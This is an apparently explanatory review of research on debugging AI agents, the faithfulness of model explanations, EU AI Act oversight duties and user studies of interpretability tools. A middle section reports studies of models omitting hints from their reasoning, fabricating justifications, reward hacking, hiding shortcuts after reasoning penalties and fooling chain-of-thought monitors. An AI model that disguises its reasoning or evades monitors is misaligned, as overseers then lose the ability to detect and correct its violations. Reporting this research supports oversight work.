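If an agent goes wrong at step 40 of 70, starting again wastes the first 39 steps, and the error may not recur. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that send one another messages. It saves every agent's state before each message, so a developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and resume from there. The tool keeps the old run and draws the new one next to it as a branch.

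Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two questions that their agents consistently got wrong, one of them about the 1977 New York Yankees. Six people looked for the errors, and described them equally well with AGDebugger and with a version that couldn't go back. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they made any edit. Eight others got a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the agent to sort a table by walks before reading the first row. Only two of the eight succeeded, and both had edited messages near the start of the run. The agents sometimes ignored later edits because they were also responding to a long history of earlier messages.

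Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because a language model can respond differently each time. A developer can check by resuming several times from the same point, with and without the edit. AGDebugger also can't undo every action. It can return the browser to an earlier page but can't recall a sent email, so an agent that sends money needs a check before the payment.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the same idea to agents that write software. A developer can pause the agent before any step, edit its prompt or its next command, and see how the files have changed so far. In a study with 12 participants, people using the tool understood a run about as well as people reading the raw logs (scores of 67% and 64%). On each of two debugging tasks, three of the five people with the tool found the bug, compared with one of the six without it. Hutter and Pradel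 call this difference statistically significant, but on a single task, a difference at least this large in the tool's favour would occur by chance about one time in five.

One of the bugs shows more convincingly why the display could help. The agent's editing command reported success but did not change the code. The log contained the same false report, while AgentStepper's view of the files showed no change.

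Newer tools give this kind of control to people who use agents as well as those who build them. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which displays a long coding run and lets the user branch off at any step with new feedback. In one case, a user went back and told the agent to settle the details of a web page's design before building it.

### What people miss in a long record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the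 log showed three items added to a shopping cart, and the user believed it although the cart held only two.

The second study tested shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The study tested the displays on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

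The third study linked the checklist to the full record and compared it with the original display on the same tasks.

| | Original display | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the agent's answer | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved some time, but people who were fooled became more confident. The checklist may have contributed, because it ticked any requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong.

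People also have trouble noticing what is missing, such as a source the agent never opened. The aquarium agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. One happened to be watching at the right moment, and the agent prompted the other.

Few people read everything in practice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. It also summarises a smaller study in which engineers paid less attention as a task went on. Today's agents make fewer mistakes than those in these studies but work for longer, so a reviewer has to read more to find each mistake.

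Starting from the result, for instance by opening the cart, can be better. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines failures that raised no alarm in one agent system in regular use. The system's 4,286 tests passed during most of the incidents. Human inspection of the product from a user's point of view caught more of these failures than any other method. A language model that reviewed the previous day's outputs also found real faults, including a fabrication, but it once reported that a complete text was cut off.

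### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most software for assessing a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system, like the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system in use.

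Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank would have to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so a list of feature attributions is neither required nor necessarily enough.

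These oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk, so in practice it probably follows the same timetable.

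## Explanations that do not match the model

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what actually produced the output. An explanation can be plausible but not faithful. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant who uses the right to an explanation that the reason was high debt. This would make sense to both the applicant and the loan officer, even if the model actually refused the application because it was on an old version of the form. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. The heatmaps in the sugar beet study looked absurd to a plant physiologist because they accurately showed that the network was using the agar.

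Asking people what they think of an explanation measures only plausibility. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had language models split their solutions to maths problems into self-contained steps, each linked to the earlier steps it depends on. Users rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text. Their ratings don't show whether the model reached its answer through those steps.

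To test faithfulness, researchers change something that should affect the explanation and check whether it does.

### Scrambling the model's parameters

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heatmaps that are supposed to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps. A network whose parameters are all random has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't have been showing what the trained network learned.

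The simplest kind of map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps changed when the parameters did, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on its way back through the network, produced almost the same maps even when the parameters changed. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided BackProp's maps by GradCAM's. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a model or any training data. Such maps may have seemed convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird".

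Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. This invented example has five pixels, two of them bright:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
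| Gradient × input, scrambled | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Dark pixels get zero whatever the network has learned, so the same two pixels light up both times. Only the signs and exact sizes differ, and a display that colours pixels by strength alone does not show the signs. Adebayo and colleagues saw this in real networks. The bird remained visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers, but when they took the signs into account, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once.

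In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The network could memorise these labels but only guess on new images. Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests.

Passing the scrambling test doesn't prove much. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that used the network's parameters to place random dots would also pass. The networks from 2018 are now mostly of historical interest, but the test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image network, built to show how patches of the image contribute to the answer, and scrambling greatly changed the network's maps.

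### Deleting the inputs that supposedly matter

Another test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. For the refused loan, replacing the applicant's debt with a typical value lowers the estimate more than replacing the credit history does. The Shapley values also rank debt first, so they pass the test. For an image, software can delete pixels one by one, starting with those ranked most important. The output should fall faster when the ranking is better.

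A fall can also occur because an image full of blank squares is unlike anything in the training data. The same doubt applies to the question-answering test, which replaced distractors with "#". Retraining the network on images with the blanks reduces the problem, but the test then applies to a different network.

Deleting a feature can also have no effect even when the feature matters. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone who has either the old form version or the risky branch's code, and applicants from that branch have both. Deleting only one leaves the estimate unchanged, so an explanation that correctly lists both would fail the test. Deleting both together reveals the effect, but someone has to think to try that pair.

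### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also train a model to use a shortcut they have chosen, so they know what a faithful explanation should show. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all pre-puberty patients in a dataset and trained a network to predict bone age. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag. They also worked with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

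To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to the shortcut, they counted the model as relying on it. They used models with a rate below 10% for every shortcut as normal models for comparison.

The team then tested four attribution methods, one method that scores the importance of named concepts, and one that ranks training images by their influence. When the researchers knew what to look for, the attribution and concept methods could reveal the tag or the stripes, but they did less well with the blur. Attribution methods also highlighted a shortcut that the model didn't use. One of the four, Guided BackProp, tends to highlight edges, so it may highlight a tag even when the model ignores it.

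The researchers looked only at explanations for images without the shortcut, to imitate an unsuspecting user. The explanations were too similar to reliably tell which models relied on the shortcut. This is partly unavoidable, since a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. A loan officer who opens only applications on the new form would also see nothing wrong.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, and some saw only predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. No explanation helped the unwarned group detect that a model relied on a shortcut. In the warned group, only the concept method helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

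The sugar beet researchers found their shortcut with heatmaps, but they were already suspicious, and the agar was in every image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. Both papers could be right if the explanations differ in ways that software can measure but people don't notice.

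### When attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can rank the same features differently even for a simple model. Suppose a risk score is 3 × debt + 1 × recent loan applications, and an applicant has a debt level of 1 and five recent applications. The gradients are 3 and 1, so debt ranks first. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 and 5, so applications rank first. Both rankings are correct. The gradient measures how much the score changes per unit of a feature, while the product measures how much the feature adds to this applicant's score compared with an applicant who has zeros for both. A loan officer can't tell from a bar chart headed "most important features" which of these it shows.

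Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement and based measures of it on their answers. One measure is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. If one method's top three are debt, income and credit history, in that order, and another's are debt, credit history and postcode, they agree on two of three. A stricter measure counts only features ranked in the same position, so here it counts only debt.

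In one study, researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to data scientists, who often chose between them by rules of thumb, such as favouring a method they already liked. A bank could just as easily choose a method because it omits features the bank would rather not disclose.

This research predates today's language models, which have added another kind of explanation to check.

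### Written reasoning as an explanation

Researchers call a language model's written reasoning its chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input when generating the rest of its output, whereas software computes a heatmap afterwards. But the text may omit some of the factors that affected the answer.

One test of whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is to add a hint to the question. If a model answers "C" to 20 of 100 questions without the hint and to 60 with it, the hint changed about 40 answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in ten of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25% in tests that Anthropic published in April 2025, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of cases.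 When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often made up arguments for those answers. For anyone checking the reasoning, a made-up argument is worse than an omission because it gives them a reason to stop looking.

The 25% doesn't mean that the other 75% of the reasoning was false. Exame also reports an objection that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava published in July 2026. They argue that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them, for instance if the model starts by working out option C and records that work accurately. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

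Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI broaden the testing in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some of their proposed tests change the situation, as a hint does. Others check whether the written reasoning reveals how the model solved the task, or whether it reveals some property of the result. They warn that the usefulness of written reasoning may be fragile under different training methods and further scaling.

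Reasoning is harder to disguise when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which a model had to solve a difficult science question while making its reasoning look as if it were about another science. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not fool a second model monitoring their reasoning without becoming significantly less accurate. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that this more recent model can often fool such monitors when it has an incentive, but that it also does worse on hard tasks when it tries. These results do little to reassure the bank, because a current model could probably judge a loan application from ten numbers without writing anything, so the reasons it writes may have had no part in the decision.

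A model's written reasoning can still reveal misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to check the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking during coding tasks. Reward hacking means earning a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Monitoring the reasoning could catch reward hacking far more often than monitoring only actions and outputs.

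But the model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the increase. A plausible excuse in the reasoning may have persuaded the monitor. The institute also warns that models from the same family can share blind spots. A monitor that judged the actions before reading the reasoning might miss fewer violations.

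Tests may also overstate how much a model reveals in ordinary use. Exame reports a November 2026 study in which OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Penalties that hide the reasons

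If a bank penalises a model for mentioning an applicant's postcode, the model can stop mentioning the postcode but keep using it. Google found evidence of this effect after it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well, in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

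During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with those features. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

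In a similar run that no longer penalized the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's explanation, although the affected run was small and not part of any released model. The result also fits earlier work at OpenAI. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi recounts that Baker and colleagues found that direct pressure on the reasoning can quickly teach models to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

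Google says it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, but that may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, reports that penalising a model when its final answer admitted a form of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. The experiments used toy tasks, but developers routinely train models on their final answers, so the same pressure could arise in ordinary training.

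### Ways around the mismatch

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation, such as GAMs. But people may learn little even from an exact description of a model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, 2020) gave 796 online workers pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and asked which would be more accurate in New York. Each worker saw bar charts of feature importance from one source. The charts for ridge and lasso, which are types of linear regression, described the models exactly. The "placebo" charts showed random numbers.

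| Source of the bar chart | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Overall, the exact explanations did no better than random numbers. The placebo may have scored 60.2% because some workers chose whichever model displayed the smaller error, which was the right answer in six of the ten examples with 27 features. Results from novices choosing between price models are also a poor guide to what a doctor would learn from a GAM. Still, the experiment shows that a chart can be perfectly faithful to the model without being useful to the reader. GAMs are also limited in what they can do, since nobody can yet build a capable chatbot as a sum of readable curves.

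A less demanding approach is to accept an approximate explanation if it is good enough for one narrow purpose. To confirm a suspected visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for the class linked to the shortcut, using images that contain it. But a developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can add it to other images and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues also did. This avoids the risk of false alarms in the heatmap. Attributions are more useful for choosing which of several hundred features to test this way.

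Narrow claims are also easier to check. The bank can test a counterfactual explanation by running the model on the changed input. A reader can check a maths solution step by step without knowing whether the model reached it that way. A loan decision is different, because the stated reasons can all be true of the applicant even if the model based its decision on the postcode.

Agreement among several explanations can be misleading because some of them are hardly independent. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, in certain networks, ε-LRP and DeepLift give the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, so matching heatmaps from all three would be no more evidence than one. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM could agree closely even about a network with random weights.

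Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. If a feature attribution ranks the form version as the most important input, and changing only the form version on a hundred applications reverses many of the decisions, the bank has good evidence that the model uses it. For language models, developers can compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity, as Anthropic did before releasing Claude Opus 4.6.

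## Whether the tools help the people who build models

An explanation can match the model exactly without helping the developer who reads it. A tool helps if its users build a better model than they would have without it, or an equally good one sooner. Few researchers have tested this directly, and two reviews of the field draw very different conclusions from the available evidence.

### Counting what people did

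Xing and colleagues conclude that their survey of 184 papers provides "unequivocal evidence" of the tools' merits. These are the full counts of what users did after looking at the display:

| Reported action | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taken through the tool | 111 | 60.3% |
| Taken outside the tool | 23 | 12.5% |
| Only envisioned | 22 | 12.0% |
| None | 28 | 15.2% |

The counts are probably reliable, since two people who independently coded the same 41 papers agreed 94% of the time. The share of papers in which someone took an action through the tool has grown to roughly 65% since 2022.

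The tools mostly support the late stages of the pipeline. Of the 118 workflows for steering a model's development, 95 display test results, while 33 display information about data preparation, 27 about training and 25 about the choice of settings. Xing and colleagues worry that the tools therefore show the symptoms of a fault more often than its cause, which is frequently in the data. Only about 15 papers describe tools for saving, restoring or managing earlier versions, which would make it easier to see whether a change had helped.

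### A cheaper search for a good model

The survey also gives a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. It treats model development as a search through all the programs that could do the job. Choosing a decision tree instead of a neural network excludes most of these programs, and limiting the tree's height excludes more. Training then follows a path through the remaining models, and changing the data, the input features or a hyperparameter changes that path. Developers can't try every path, so they need to learn quickly from each run where to look next.

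To compare ways of learning this, Xing and colleagues use a measure that Chen and Golan proposed in 2016. In simplified form, it is

benefit relative to cost = (compression − distortion) / cost

Compression is the amount of uncertainty that a step removes, and distortion is the error it introduces by leaving things out.

Suppose the bank's loan model has started to make more errors, and there are eight equally likely causes. That is 3 bits of uncertainty, because 2³ = 8. The overall error rate is compatible with all eight causes, so it removes none of the uncertainty. A chart of errors by branch and month rules out six causes, which removes 2 bits. If the analyst needs two minutes to read the chart, that is 1 bit per minute. Reading 1,000 loan records at a minute each might identify the cause with certainty, but it would take almost 17 hours and remove only 0.003 bits per minute.

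This shows how a display could be worth using. Its benefit depends on the distortion, which the survey did not measure. If the chart leads the analyst to discard the true cause, the bank would be better off without it. The counts of actions don't show whether the displays helped, since a developer who changes a setting after looking at a chart may make the model worse.

### What a case study can show

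Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, looked for papers that checked the results of such changes. They started with 414 papers, kept those whose tools were meant to let people intervene in a model's development, and read 52 closely. The sample includes CNNVis, DeepEyes, DGMTracker, DataDebugger, Errudite and the What-If Tool.

| Evidence in the paper | Papers out of 52 |
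|---|---|
| A case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| At least one action that somebody actually took | 27 |
| At least one action that an expert took | 15 |
| A description or measurement of an action's effect on the pipeline | 19 |
| A measurement of users' performance | 8 |

Another 15 papers describe only hypothetical actions, and ten describe none. Xing and colleagues found concrete actions in a larger share of papers, partly because their review covers different years and uses different criteria. But the main disagreement is about what a reported action proves.

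In a typical case study, an expert or one of the toolmakers explores a dataset with the tool and describes what they found. Subramonyam and Hullman compare this to an existence proof, because it shows that the tool can help at least once. To show that it helps on average, researchers would have to study more cases and compare them with what experts do without the tool. In this invented example, ten engineers try to improve the bank's model:

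| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Three engineers | Five engineers | Two engineers | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | +4 | +1 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Without the tool | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1.8 |

The toolmakers could truthfully report that an engineer used the tool and gained four points, and leave out that the ten engineers would have done slightly better without it. The same doubt applies to the CNNVis expert's repair of a stuck network.

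The choice of cases makes the problem worse. Papers usually present one to three successful examples and rarely mention how long the authors searched for them. In several papers, the experts who judged the tool had also helped design it. Many use datasets whose patterns researchers already know, such as ImageNet (nine papers), CIFAR-10 (seven) and MNIST (six), so the toolmakers may end up designing displays that confirm those patterns.

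Subramonyam and Hullman accept case studies as a reasonable way to explore new designs, but they object to papers that draw general conclusions from them. They ask authors to report the model's performance before and after a change, how long users took to learn the tool, and where users got confused.

Some newer evaluations still have these limits. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) tests its tool with a case study and two experts, who think aloud while answering questions about a model. *CUVE* (2026) compares a visual tool with Python programming in a study of 16 people. Non-experts rated the tool 16.3 points higher than Python on a standard usability questionnaire, and twelve participants complained that patterns were hard to find with Python. These responses show which one people preferred, but not who understood the data better.

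*ExCritique* (2026) describes a more informative comparison. Sixteen participants with machine-learning experience judged a model's explanations of its answers about images. Each participant used both an interactive view and a spreadsheet-like display with the same quality scores, so any difference in performance would have to come from how people could explore the scores.

### Explaining a fault away

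The distortion in the cost-benefit argument depends partly on how people read charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists reading them. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a task that used census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a trained model, and answered questions meant to expose the problems. Six had a GAM with its curves, and five had SHAP charts of a more complex model.

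| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data come from 1994 and may be out of date | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages have been filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two features contain the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours are grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| The same type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

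The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, so these figures are generous. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

A user can see the effect of a data fault and still accept it, as happened with the missing ages. The researchers had set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's estimates jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump on the GAM's curve and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The curve correctly showed what the model had learned, but the participant took it as evidence that the pattern was real.

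Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. One did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that a widely used package must display them for a reason. Two others stopped relying on a tool because it explained less than they had expected. Many participants also misjudged the features' contributions because they didn't notice that the charts used different scales.

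Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners, who saw ready-made charts of the same models. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready.

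People who saw the GAM's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people who saw SHAP's. Yet only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant on charts that explained one prediction, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two types of chart. More experienced practitioners read the charts better and were more cautious about using the model.

Every participant had one of the tools, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed more without it.

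### Faster but less accurate

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a comparison group. They registered their hypotheses in advance and divided 119 practitioners into five groups. One had an ordinary programming notebook with a trained model. Two also had static charts, from either a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool. All worked with similar census data and answered the same five multiple-choice questions, such as which change would raise a person's predicted income above $50,000.

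| Average per group | Notebook only | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Time on the questions (minutes) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The four groups with tools took about a fifth of the time and scored about 17 percentage points lower. Their scores were barely above the 40% that guessing would average, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

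The experiment compared ready-made displays with explanations that people had to find or build for themselves, so it does not show that people understand models better without explanations. The notebook group had hints with code for measuring how important each feature was, and a link to software for explaining single predictions. Some used that software, and others relied on statistical tests they already knew.

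The test may also have put the tool groups at a disadvantage. For each question, the researchers wrote one wrong answer that would look right to someone who only glanced at the charts. In one question, participants saw the contributions to a person's prediction but not the prediction itself. The model's constant term pointed strongly towards a low income, but the contributions added up to a high one. The notebook group saw that chart only if they opened the hint.

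### Settling for a good enough answer

Kaur and colleagues explain their results through bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited time, information and mental capacity. Instead of comparing every option, people often choose the first one that seems good enough, which researchers call satisficing. This is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when an attractive chart makes a wrong answer seem good enough.

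The theory correctly predicted that people with static charts would spend less time and effort and make more mistakes. The researchers also expected the interactive dashboards to hold people's attention for longer and improve their answers, but the dashboards did neither. Participants found them tiring, and one called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". Kaur and colleagues concluded that people take shortcuts both when a display is too easy and when it is too demanding, and that the notebook was somewhere in between. They may be right, but they added the claim about demanding displays after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

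The participants' answers only weakly support the theory. Three of the five options for each question were meant to seem plausible, so people who guessed would choose a plausible one 60% of the time. The tool groups did so in 280 of 470 answers, which is also 60%. They chose a plausible but wrong option 43% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from guessing. Hurried guessing would explain these figures about as well as reliance on mental shortcuts.

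The notebook group may also have done better because it had to do more of the work. Its members read documentation and wrote code much more often than the other participants did, and people can learn a lot about a model while getting a chart to work. Payment could have contributed too, because everyone received a $25 gift card regardless of score, so people who had a quick answer had little reason to keep looking.

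Misreading is another possible cause, since few people in the 2020 survey could describe what the charts showed. A further experiment could separate these explanations by requiring everyone to spend 15 minutes on the questions. This should narrow the gap if haste is the main problem, but if people misread the charts, extra time alone would help less than training in how to read them.

More accurate participants tended to be less confident in their answers and more suspicious that the data contained errors. These correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.30 in absolute value, and the researchers treat them as ideas for later studies. Experience didn't prevent satisficing, though people who had used such tools more were slightly less likely to pick the answer that merely looked right on the chart.

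### Explanations that persuade colleagues

Developers also use explanations for purposes that these tests don't measure. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, several of them in banking or finance, for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). They distinguish between people who build a model, people who rely on its output, and model breakers. Breakers are domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for problems the builders have missed.

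Much of this work begins before a model exists. At some companies, builders and auditors together write a document that explains what each feature means and why using it would be legal. One data engineer at a large bank said that designing features with the compliance team made it easier to gain the team's trust later.

During testing, builders look at individual cases, rank the features by importance and compare versions of the model. One builder found the fifth or sixth most important feature more useful than the first, because the top ones were usually obvious. Many had tried LIME and SHAP but were generally uneasy about them. One got very different results from LIME each time the random seed changed. This builder found SHAP more consistent, but was not sure it was good enough.

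Practitioners also used explanations to win their colleagues' trust. One gave auditors and lawyers plots they could show their superiors. Over time, this earned the team less monitoring and more freedom to choose models. At another bank, sales representatives wanted explanations that showed how to get a refused loan approved.

These benefits to the people involved don't depend on the model being good. In the 2020 survey, some people, including one who had seen the scrambled version, built a convincing story from the charts and planned to use it to persuade a customer that the model was ready. A participant in the interviews by Hong and colleagues warned that teams can come to trust a model because everyone around them does, and then build more models on top of it.

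Some companies build a model mainly to learn from it. One cared more about learning which features of its service brought users back than about predicting who would return. A tool could help with the first goal without improving the model's accuracy, so counting only accuracy gains may understate the tool's value. But the company would still need to test what it learned, for example by changing the service for some users and comparing their return rate with that of other users.

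Hong and colleagues recruited their participants through acquaintances and referrals, and relied on what people said they did. The interviews are better evidence of why companies want explanations than of how well the explanations work.

### Where studies find a benefit

A recent controlled study favours a tool for supervising AI agents that do data science. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that reads an agent's log while the agent works, summarises it at five levels of detail and marks suspicious steps. The user can drag a step into a chat window to question or correct it, and the assistant can write a short program to check an intermediate result.

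Chen and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists before designing MUSE. Some looked at intermediate steps only if the final output seemed wrong, and several struggled to tell the agent exactly which step to change. In the later experiment, 15 people each worked under one of three conditions. Those with MUSE finished in 17 minutes on average, 35% faster than one comparison group and 9% faster than the other, which implies averages of about 26 and 19 minutes for those groups. With so few people, the two-minute difference could easily be luck, and the larger one is also uncertain.

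People who used MUSE also felt more confident in their results, but neither speed nor confidence shows that the results were right. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, people with tools were much faster too, and more confident participants tended to be less accurate.

The 2015 EluciDebug experiment is stronger evidence because it measured the resulting classifier. People who could edit the words the classifier used ended the session with a better one than people who could only label messages. The first group could change the model directly and see the effect at once, while participants in both studies led by Kaur mainly had to interpret charts. That difference may matter, but EluciDebug's classifier was also much simpler than the models in the later studies.

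A company could test a tool on its own engineers by planting a fault in a copy of its data, giving half of them the tool, and counting how many in each half find the fault. Most companies would struggle to find enough engineers. If 60% of people find the fault with the tool and 40% without it, a study needs about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The company could use fewer engineers if each worked both with and without the tool, on different faults and in varying order. Participants in *ExCritique* used both of its displays in this way.

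## Whether explanations improve decisions made with a model

Unlike the engineers who built the model, a loan officer reviewing one application only has to decide whether to follow the model's estimate for that application. An explanation helps if it leads to more correct decisions. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, and the answer depends heavily on what they compare those decisions with.

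### Three comparisons

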